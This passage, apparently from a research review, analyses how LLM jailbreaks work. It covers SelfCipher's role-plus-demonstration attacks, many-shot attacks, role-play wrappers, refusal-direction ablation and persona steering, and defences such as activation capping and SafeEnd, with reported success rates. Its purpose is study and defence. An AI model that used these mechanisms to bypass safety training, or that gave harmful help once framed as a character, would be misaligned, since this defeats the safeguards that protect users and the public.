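The two failures also call for different training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt expect neither failure to disappear as models grow. They suggest that developers may have to build human values into pre-training to resolve competing objectives fully. Mismatched generalization calls for safety training that covers every form of input the model can read. Developers can't train on every possible cipher, but GPT-5's refusals suggest that safety behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar ones. In the comparison below,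 SelfCipher matches the plain-language attacks in every row except perhaps the last.

| | Plain-language attacks | Encoded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must be able to do | Follow instructions or continue a pattern | Also decode the request, and sometimes write the answer in code |
| Whether a text filter can read the request | Yes, including any demonstrations | Only if it can decode the text |
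| Whether a text filter can read the answer | Yes, unless the prompt asks for a disguised answer | Only if the answer is in plain text or the filter can decode it |
| Loss of answer quality | Usually small on capable models, though a persona may produce evasive answers | Larger for complex ciphers, and smaller on more capable models |
| Safety training that addresses the attack | Refusing harmful requests despite a role or harmful examples, while still accepting harmless role-play | Refusing harmful requests in any form the model can read, including unfamiliar ciphers |

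## Why might a role and demonstrations succeed together when each fails alone?

GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the English questions about crime when given only SelfCipher's role instructions, 1.0% when given only its demonstrations, and 70.9% when given both. A jump that large suggests that the two parts interact, but it could also come from separate effects that add up on a scale other than percentages. One theory of in-context learning provides such a scale.

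### Inferring who is speaking

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) treat in-context learning as inference about what produced the text so far. In their example, a prompt gives Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and stops after Marie Curie's name. GPT-3 continues with "Polish". They argue that the model learned from biographies that names and nationalities go together, and that the examples indicate this pattern is in use.

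Xie and colleagues call the hidden source of a document its concept. In a jailbreak, the concept could be the character who is speaking. The model's answer is then a weighted mix of what each character would say, as in the earlier example of the assistant and the reckless adviser. The theory adds a rule for how the weights change. For a character c, the alternative c′ and the text so far x, Bayes' theorem gives

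P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after reading the text. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the text than c′ does.

Suppose the odds that the speaker is a village poet rather than the ordinary assistant start at 1 to 10,000. A description of the poet multiplies the odds by 100, and each rhyming answer multiplies them by 10.

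| Prompt | Odds of the poet | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Role only | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |
| Three rhyming answers only | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| Role and three rhyming answers | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The role multiplies the odds by 100 with or without the rhymes, but it raises the probability by one percentage point for the plain question and by 82 points for the prompt with rhymes.

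Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A probability p has log-odds L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts them back. The poet starts at −9.2, the role adds 4.6 and the rhymes add 6.9, for a total of 2.3. The conversion back to a probability follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is steepest in the middle. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.01% to only 0.07%, but raises one of 50% to 88%. Two changes that each have a negligible effect alone can therefore raise the probability substantially together.

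Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a predictor of this kind converges on the right concept. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that each example adds more information about the concept than is lost to the prompt's unnatural format. Their experiments used small networks and synthetic text, so they show that in-context learning can arise this way, but not that it does in a chat model after safety training.

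### A formula for demonstrations and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on real chat models. They varied the number of demonstrations and also steered the model along a direction that they had computed from two contrasting sets of examples. Their formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

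Here b is the starting log-odds of the target behaviour, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly the effect of additional ones shrinks. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior and demonstrations as evidence.

The demonstrations were yes-or-no personality questions answered as one kind of person would answer them, as in the psychopathy test by Anil and colleagues. Five datasets of 1,000 questions each covered psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. They did not ask it for harmful help, so the formula's success here doesn't show that it also describes refusals.

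On Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted the four constants to average behaviour at some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities, averaged over the five datasets, was 0.98. It was also 0.98 on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 on Gemma 2 9B. The 70B model began to match the persona after only a few demonstrations. These correlations are impressive, but somewhat less so because every curve rises from near zero to near one, and many S-shaped formulas would fit such curves closely.

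The formula also gives the number of demonstrations at which the target behaviour becomes as likely as not. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B. Near the crossover, a small change in steering or in the number of demonstrations could change the behaviour sharply. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) had earlier proposed that in-context learning can shift suddenly from one concept to another. A steep rise near the crossover would fit the tests in which five demonstrations had almost no effect on GPT-4 and ten succeeded nearly half the time.

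The formula does not always fit. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance instead of towards the persona, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages better than individual responses.

### What a role could save

With invented values of b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are −8 + 2√N, so the crossover is at (8/2)² = 16 demonstrations. If a role adds 4 to the log-odds, the crossover falls to (4/2)² = 4 demonstrations.

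| Demonstrations | Probability without the role | Probability with the role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 16 | 50% | 98.2% |

Four demonstrations alone and the role alone each reach 1.8%, but together they reach 50%. In this example, an attacker with a suitable role could therefore use a quarter as many demonstrations.

Treating a role prompt as a shift of this kind is an added assumption. Bigelow and colleagues changed the hidden states directly, whereas a role is more text for the model to read. In Bayesian terms, the complete sum is

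log-odds = log prior odds + evidence from the role + evidence from the demonstrations, given the role

The effects of the role and the demonstrations simply add on the log-odds scale only if the demonstrations count for the same amount with and without the role. If the role said that the poet writes only limericks, for example, three rhyming couplets would be evidence against the poet being the writer. SelfCipher's instructions claim that the conversation is in code, which might well change how the model interprets the demonstrations that follow. If so, the role and the demonstrations would interact even on the log-odds scale.

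### SelfCipher on the log-odds scale

Yuan and colleagues reported only percentages, but their two-by-two table is enough for a rough check that they did not make. If the two parts simply add in log-odds, the odds of an unsafe answer must satisfy

odds(plain) = odds(role only) × odds(demonstrations only) / odds(both)

For GPT-4 in English, this is 0.0309 × 0.0101 / 2.436, or about 0.00013. Pure addition therefore fits the results exactly if GPT-4 answers plain requests unsafely about 0.013% of the time. The same calculation for all four combinations of model and language gives these values:

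| Model and language | Plain-request rate needed | Added by the role | Added by the demonstrations | Chance of no unsafe answers in 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 0.013% | 5.5 | 4.4 | 97% |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 0.021% | 5.4 | 3.2 | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.84% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5, Chinese | 0.72% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 24% |

Yuan and colleagues found no unsafe answers to the plain requests in any of the four cases. With 199 questions, zero is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.5%, so it doesn't exclude any of the values in the table. The GPT-3.5 rows fit less well. If the two languages were independent samples, both would give zero only about 4% of the time, but they aren't independent because the questions are translations of each other.

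The jump from 1% and 3% to 71% need not mean that the role and the demonstrations amplify each other's effects. If the effects simply add, that would also explain why each part alone affected GPT-3.5 more, while the combination affected GPT-4 more. GPT-3.5 would start closer to the steep part of the curve, so even small pushes would produce unsafe answers. GPT-4 would start much further down, but each part would push it harder.

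The calculation can't show that the effects of the role and the demonstrations add, because the plain-request rate was chosen to make the sum correct. The next table shows what simple addition would predict for the combined prompt in English at other plain-request rates.

| Assumed plain-request rate | Predicted for GPT-4 | Predicted for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 51% |
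| 0.1% | 24% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 76% | 98% |
| Measured with both parts | 70.9% | 38.2% |

If both models' true rate of unsafe answers to plain requests were 0.1%, GPT-4's measured 70.9% would be far above its predicted rate, meaning the two parts reinforce each other, while GPT-3.5's 38.2% would be far below its own, meaning they interfere. At a rate of 0.013%, about one plain request in 7,800 would get an unsafe answer, so a test set of 199 is too small to measure GPT-4's rate without the role or demonstrations.

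A second problem is that each rate is an average over many different questions. Suppose half the questions are mild, with starting log-odds of −4, and half are severe, at −12, and that the role and the demonstrations each add exactly 4 to every question. The average rates are then 0.9% for plain requests, 25% with either part and 50% with both. Someone who applied the formula to those averages would expect 92% with both parts and wrongly conclude that the parts interfere with each other. Averages can also seem to add even when the parts interact on individual questions. Yuan and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so each percentage is the share of questions that received an unsafe answer, not the chance of an unsafe answer on repeated tries.

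One comparison doesn't depend on the plain-request rate. In the Chinese version of the test that replaced the code with a real language, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time with demonstrations alone, 9.6% with the remaining instructions added, and 53.3% with the full prompt. In percentage points, the remaining instructions seem to account for about a sixth of the increase. In log-odds, they added about 3.1 out of 5.4, or more than half. The 0.5% is a single unsafe answer, so the fraction is very uncertain, but the choice of scale can greatly change how important one part of a prompt appears.

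### What safety training would change

If the account is right, safety training could work by lowering the starting log-odds, by reducing the effect of each demonstration, or both. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these apart in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They used Bayes' theorem to derive a curve with separate terms for the prior, the speed of learning and how well the model knows each task. They then fitted the curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning.

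The tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but it still adopted that behaviour after enough demonstrations. Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning changed how readily the model adopts the behaviour, but not its ability to learn it from a prompt. This agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary training raised the intercept of the many-shot power law without flattening the slope. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on small models trained from scratch, fine-tuning on good examples mainly changed the prior, while a method that compares good and bad answers also changed the models' knowledge of the tasks.

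*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), a theoretical paper, proves within its own framework that if a behaviour keeps a probability above zero, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. It cites malicious personas in ChatGPT jailbreaks as a real example. The proof doesn't give the required prompt length, which is what matters in practice.

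### The same combination as a defence

By the same reasoning, a developer who tells the model that it is a safe assistant and then shows it examples of refusing harmful requests should get more protection than from the role alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, derived this prediction from Bayes' theorem and tested it on small open models. They compared a safe role with an instruction that made safe answers the model's task, each with and without three demonstrations of refusal. The table shows the share of safe responses when they applied six known jailbreaks to the AdvBench requests.

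| Model | Safe role | Role and refusals | Safe task | Task and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

The demonstrations helped the role on three of the five models, but they made the model less safe in six of the ten comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that refusals improved the role by 2.2 points on average. That average excludes the model in reasoning mode, although their average for the task instruction includes it. With all five models included, the role lost 0.9 points on average.

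These results count against simple addition, since three examples of refusal should never be evidence for a character who complies. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the demonstrations drawing the model's attention away from the task instruction. They did not measure that attention or test the demonstrations without a system prompt, so the experiment lacks the fourth condition needed for a check like the one on SelfCipher. Still, extra text in a prompt evidently does more than add evidence for one character or another.

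A smaller difficulty for the theory is that harmless demonstrations lowered SelfCipher's rate of unsafe answers, as if they were evidence for the ordinary assistant. A reckless character could also answer a harmless question normally, so these examples should be only weak evidence of who is speaking. Such a character would probably answer in a different tone, which might explain the drop, but the theory didn't predict its size beforehand.

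### Does a good fit mean that the model uses Bayes' theorem?

A formula can predict behaviour without describing how the model produces it. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with three others, including the power law, on seven chat models, and most differences in fit were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that test used the small synthetic models. Arora and colleagues state that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

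Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier studies had found that demonstrations lose value according to a power law. The discount does not follow from Bayes' theorem. For an ideal learner of the kind they describe, every consistent demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, so α would be zero.

A more direct test is to look for behaviour that a Bayesian learner could not show. Suppose a model has read a series of coin tosses and puts the chance of heads at 30%. If it generates the next toss and then predicts the one after, its predictions should still average 30% over many runs, because its own output taught it nothing about the coin. This requirement is called the martingale property. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) report violations of it in three experiments. They also found that uncertainty did not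 shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires, and they conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their result rules out exact Bayesian inference in the settings they tested, but a model that is only roughly Bayesian could also violate the property, and the Bayesian account could still give useful predictions about jailbreaks.

### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

The main rival account compares in-context learning to training. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) starts from attention, the operation by which a model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query, q. The model adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. If one leaves out the step that makes the weights sum to one, the result can be written as

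(W₀ + ΔW)q

W₀ comes from the text of the question and ΔW from the demonstrations. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights during training, also adds a correction ΔW computed from examples, so the paper describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. The stored weights stay the same, but the demonstrations act like a small update for the current token.

On this account, harmful demonstrations act like a brief round of training on harmful answers. A role instruction also consists of earlier tokens, so the same algebra would give it a ΔW too, and the two corrections would add within that simplified layer. A real model has many layers with other operations between them, so the effects on the output needn't add. Either this account or the Bayesian one could explain a large joint effect from two small contributions, so SelfCipher's results can't be used to choose between them.

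The evidence for implicit fine-tuning comes mostly from narrow settings. According to *Learning without training* (2025), which develops a related idea about implicit weight updates, work on standard models has largely used prompts made of input-output pairs. Other studies used simplified linear models trained for the purpose. Few-shot demonstrations are input-output pairs, but a role instruction isn't.

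The two accounts may also be compatible, since one describes what the model infers and the other how it might compute it. They differ most clearly on new patterns. In Xie and colleagues' theory, a prompt can only select a concept the model already has, whereas fine-tuning can teach it something new. Yuan and colleagues' invented ciphers failed even with more than ten demonstrations, which fits selection better. However, Bigelow and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to learn a scrambled set of labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, though this took many more demonstrations than the personas did.

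## What changes inside the model when a visible request is no longer refused?

The Bayesian account of in-context learning describes what a model infers from a prompt, but not how it computes the answer. With open models, researchers can read the hidden states as the model runs, change them, and see whether its behaviour changes. Their results suggest that a model can comply with a request while its hidden states still represent that request as harmful.

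### The refusal direction

Most of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024). The method, difference of means, computes the arrow in the earlier map example. Researchers average the hidden states of harmful requests and of harmless ones at a chosen layer and position, then subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

As in the experiments from *Base LLMs refuse too*, adding this direction increases refusals and removing it reduces them.

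Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, also removed random directions to test whether removing any direction at all would disrupt a model's safety training. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests.

| Model | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 50.5% | 8.0% |
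| Mistral 7B | 26.5% | 50.0% | 27.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 9.0% |

Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Bosco and Srinivasan also rotated Llama's refusal direction to fit Falcon-Mamba's hidden states. Removing this rotated direction raised Falcon-Mamba's rate to 44.0%, about as much as removing its own did. Very different networks therefore seem to represent refusal in similar ways.

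Even so, about half of the requests got no harmful answer. Bosco and Srinivasan describe their direction as the dominant one among several that affect refusal. A difference of means also captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of requests. With plain requests, the ones that describe something harmful are also the ones the model is about to refuse, so the method can't separate harmfulness from refusal.

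### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated harmfulness from refusal. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), that work located harmfulness at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without changing the model's internal judgement that the request was harmful.

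A chat model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it because of the order in which it processes text. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model processes the request, then the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, and computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state at the last of these tokens. Information about harm can affect that word only if attention carries it forward from the request and later layers use it to favour a refusal. Other instructions in the prompt affect the same hidden state and may favour a different opening. Similarly, a model can represent a question as French and still answer in English because the prompt asked for English.

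Chowdhury and colleagues also cite a role-play study in which models gave harmful help even though their written reasoning acknowledged the risk.

### A role-play prompt and its harmless twin

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for where role-play interferes in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They wrote four "wrappers", fixed texts that surround a readable request with a persona, a scenario and instructions about the answer. The wrappers presented the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a simulated attack to test defences, or historical case analysis.

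The harmful requests came from AdvBench (520) and HarmBench (400). For each, the researchers wrote a harmless twin with the same topic, grammatical form and requested format. For example, a question about getting into a neighbour's shed could become one about securing your own. Comparing twins removes many irrelevant differences that an ordinary difference of means would include.

Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a wrapper, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers. Role-play may not account for all of this drop, because the plain prompts included a system message that called the model a helpful assistant and the wrapped prompts did not. Only Gemma was tested without this difference, because its template doesn't accept a system message.

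Chowdhury and colleagues then took the requests that a model refused in plain form and divided them by whether the wrapper had removed the refusal. For each group they subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless twins from the average for the harmful requests. If r is this harm contrast without the wrapper and δ is the contrast with it, the projection score is

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

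A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. In the map example, r was three steps east. If the wrapped contrast is 2.4 steps east and one step north, the score is (2.4 × 3)/9 = 0.8. If it is 0.3 steps east, the score is 0.1, however far north it is.

The researchers calculated the score at two positions. They call it harmfulness retention at the request's own tokens and refusal transfer at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. The figures below are for the later layers on AdvBench. They cover three of the four models because Qwen3 did not have requests in both groups.

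| Position | Refusal lost | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| Where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

When the wrapper removed the refusal, most of the harm contrast was still present at the request, but little of it remained where the answer began. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. They found a similar pattern with automatically generated role-play prompts.

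Gemma had no system message in either condition, so the system message can't explain its result. On AdvBench, it scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, compared with 0.26 at the start of the answer when it still refused. The contrast at the start of the answer shrank to a quarter of its original length and also changed direction.

Two features of the result make it less decisive. Even when the model kept refusing, the score at the start of the answer was below a third of its original value. Most of the drop therefore came with the wrapper whether or not the model refused, and the scores when it refused and when it didn't differ by only 0.12 to 0.21. The order of the prompt also favours a high score at the request, because the answer instructions come later and can't affect the hidden states there. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions receive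 different context, and they do not claim to have identified the mechanism that connects them.

### Which part of the role-play mattered

A separate experiment tested all eight combinations of the persona, the scenario and the answer instructions, this time with the same policy on system messages throughout. It used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. An automated judge measured harmful compliance, meaning concrete help towards a harmful goal. These figures are averages over the four models, both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

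| Part added | Parts already present | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Answer instructions | +38.4 points |
| Answer instructions | Scenario | +53.7 points |
| Persona | Scenario and answer instructions | +12.4 points |

The scenario and the answer instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present, as did SelfCipher's role and demonstrations. In both cases, the effects might add on the log-odds scale. The first two rows also imply that answer instructions without a scenario produced 15.3 points more harmful compliance than a scenario without answer instructions.

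The persona added the least harm, but it also had less room to add any, because the task framing and the answer rules had already made many of the answers harmful. Still, much of what people call role-play in these wrappers was that framing and those rules, which don't require a character.

### Undoing the changes

A weaker signal at the start of the answer could be a by-product of compliance rather than its cause. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by editing the hidden states there without changing the prompt. In wrapped prompts, they added the missing part of the harm contrast, r − δ. With the best settings, the models refused every request that the wrapper had got through. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests had the opposite effect, and in one case the model no longer refused 96.8% of them. The researchers computed these edits on the same requests they used to test them,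 so the figures are best-case results.

They tested a separate edit for each part of the wrapper on 258 AdvBench requests left out of the calculation. Each edit moved the hidden states towards their average when that part was absent, but left its text in the prompt. The table shows the change in harmful compliance in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

| Part whose effect the edit reversed | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
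|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, no persona in the prompt | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Answer instructions, no persona in the prompt | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario, persona in the prompt | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Answer instructions, persona in the prompt | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Every edit reduced harmful compliance when there was no persona. Adding a persona made most of the effects much smaller, and on Qwen3 they disappeared. An edit that works on a role-play prompt may therefore fail if a paragraph about a character is added.

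The edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. Reversing the scenario's effect raised refusals of the harmless twins by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma. The edit therefore restores a tendency to refuse but not the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues studied Llama more closely, using only the wrapper about a simulated attack. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with those the same heads produced for the request without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. For the answer instructions, the most influential component they tested was a feed-forward module, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. Replacing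 its output lowered harmful compliance by 33.3 points.

Inserting these outputs into a prompt that lacked the relevant part had less effect, with the heads raising harmful compliance by 20.5 points and the module by 10.9. The components evidently contribute to the jailbreak but do not reproduce it by themselves. Further tests failed to show how they pass information to later layers, so the researchers claim only that the components have a causal influence, not that they form a complete circuit. The researchers also did not have people check a representative sample of the judge's labels, but at least 145 of the 516 labels would have to be wrong to erase the effect of the three heads.

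### Moving away from the Assistant

The edits so far concern harm and refusal. If Marks and colleagues are right that refusal belongs to the Assistant character, the hidden states should also show whether the model is still playing that character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this signal in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

They began with 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model removed the answers that did not express the role well enough. The role vector is the average hidden state over the remaining answers.

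The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's ordinary answers lay almost at the consultant end. On a scale from one extreme role to the other, they were 0.03 from that end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end on the other main directions.

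Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as another difference of means:

v = mean(ordinary answers) − mean(role vectors)

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt a role completely. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, some models wrote mystical or theatrical prose.

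Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 1,100 persona-question pairs from a dataset by Shah and colleagues. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly lowered these rates, and steering away from it raised them slightly.

Steering increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The steered model usually still answered but gave harmless advice. When Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked about disrupting polluting businesses, it normally suggested property damage, but after steering it suggested boycotts. Zhang and colleagues had found personas that removed refusals without adding many harmful answers. Together, the two results show that refusal and harmlessness can change separately.

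### Keeping the model within a range

Constant steering also affects conversations that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes a hidden state only when it falls too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length one, h·v is the state's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5.

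The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded across ordinary and role-play answers, which is about where the average ordinary answer lies. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With starting rates like those above, the models would still give harmful answers to between a quarter and a third of the prompts after a 60% cut. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these tests, so these settings might do somewhat worse on new prompts.

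The threshold depends on the language too. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random variation can't explain most of the difference.

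In all 30 other languages, the model's average ordinary state was below the threshold calibrated on English. Capping at that threshold would therefore alter normal answers in those languages, most of all those with little text on the web.

The difference in direction mattered less for jailbreaks. Yoo and colleagues combined a prompt that casts the model as a harmful character with 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages. Qwen gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests without steering, 22.9% with strong steering towards the Assistant and 57.7% with steering away from it. When steering away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate by 2.1 points on average. That is a small difference for axes that point in such different directions, so the part they share may account for most of the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and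 no person checked the translations, which could have affected the comparison, especially in less common languages.

### Two directions against one role-play attack

Bosco and Srinivasan found that strengthening the refusal direction was not enough to stop a role-play jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak does more than weaken refusal. After this edit, many of Falcon-Mamba's answers opened with a refusal and then returned to the harmful task. Of 200 answers, 169 began with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before the edit. The persona was still in the prompt and apparently drew the model back into character as it wrote.

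They therefore also computed a persona direction, the change that the role-play text makes to the hidden state of a harmful request. They then tried strengthening refusal, suppressing the persona direction, and doing both.

| Edit to Falcon-Mamba 7B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona direction | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona direction did almost nothing on its own but helped considerably when the edit also strengthened refusal. If the two effects added in log-odds, the combined rate would be about 35%, twice the measured rate. Log-odds comparisons can mislead when the rates are averages over different requests, but this comparison has a measured starting rate, which the SelfCipher comparison lacked.

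These figures cover only Falcon-Mamba, and the result did not carry over well to other models. On Mistral 7B, a transformer like the other chat models in this section, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play from 63.5% to 78.0%. Using both edits in a different set-up lowered the rate from 86.0% to 51.0%. The combination failed on two other architectures, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, and Bosco and Srinivasan say the correction must be calibrated for each model.

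How well the persona and refusal directions can be separated depends partly on where in the model they are read. Each layer computes an output and adds it to a running total, the hidden state, which later layers receive. In the hidden states of Mistral and Llama, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.76, so removing one also removed much of the other. In the attention module's output, before it is added to the hidden state, the similarity was between −0.11 and 0.17.

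On Mistral, a stronger persona attack succeeded 97.0% of the time. At the attention output, strengthening refusal lowered this to 77.0%, suppressing the persona to 96.0%, and doing both to 5.0%. When the same two edits were made in the running total, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Persona and refusal can therefore look like one property or two, depending on where researchers measure them.

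Calling this a "persona direction" may also be an overstatement, because the direction reflects everything the role-play text adds to a prompt, including any rules about the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues found that those rules can matter more than the character.

### Demonstrations and the position of a refusal

Demonstrations change the hidden states too. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 1 to 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful question and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They plotted these states on a two-dimensional map made from harmful and harmless requests without demonstrations.

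With one demonstration, the model's internal states lay among those of the harmful requests. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. With two, four and eight, they fell between these two positions, in order. The pattern was similar on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift with the implicit fine-tuning account described earlier. Their approximation for the change in the hidden state has the form

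change ≈ −(η/N) × (sum of the effects of N demonstrations)

where η sets the size of each implicit training step. Because the formula divides by N, it gives the average effect of a demonstration. If η stays fixed, adding more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't increase the change, which is what the theory has to explain. The drift is an observation and stands without the formula.

A defence called SafeEnd is based on the same idea. It adds one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's real question. The table shows how often an attack with 32 demonstrations succeeded on HarmBench, as judged by a trained classifier.

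| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The rates without SafeEnd are uncertain. For Qwen, Chen and colleagues report 39.5% with 32 demonstrations in one place, but 22.0% with 32 and 39.5% with 256 in another. With SafeEnd, the rates on the two open models stayed at about 4% or below in all tests with up to 256 demonstrations.

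On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This may help explain why refusals placed before an attacker's demonstrations only partially protected Vicuna in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues argue that the safe example moves the representation of the harmful question back into the refusal region. But they measured only the drop in attack success and did not plot the hidden states with the example in the prompt. An example that comes after the question also can't change the hidden states at the question's tokens. Any correction must happen at later tokens, where the model prepares its answer.

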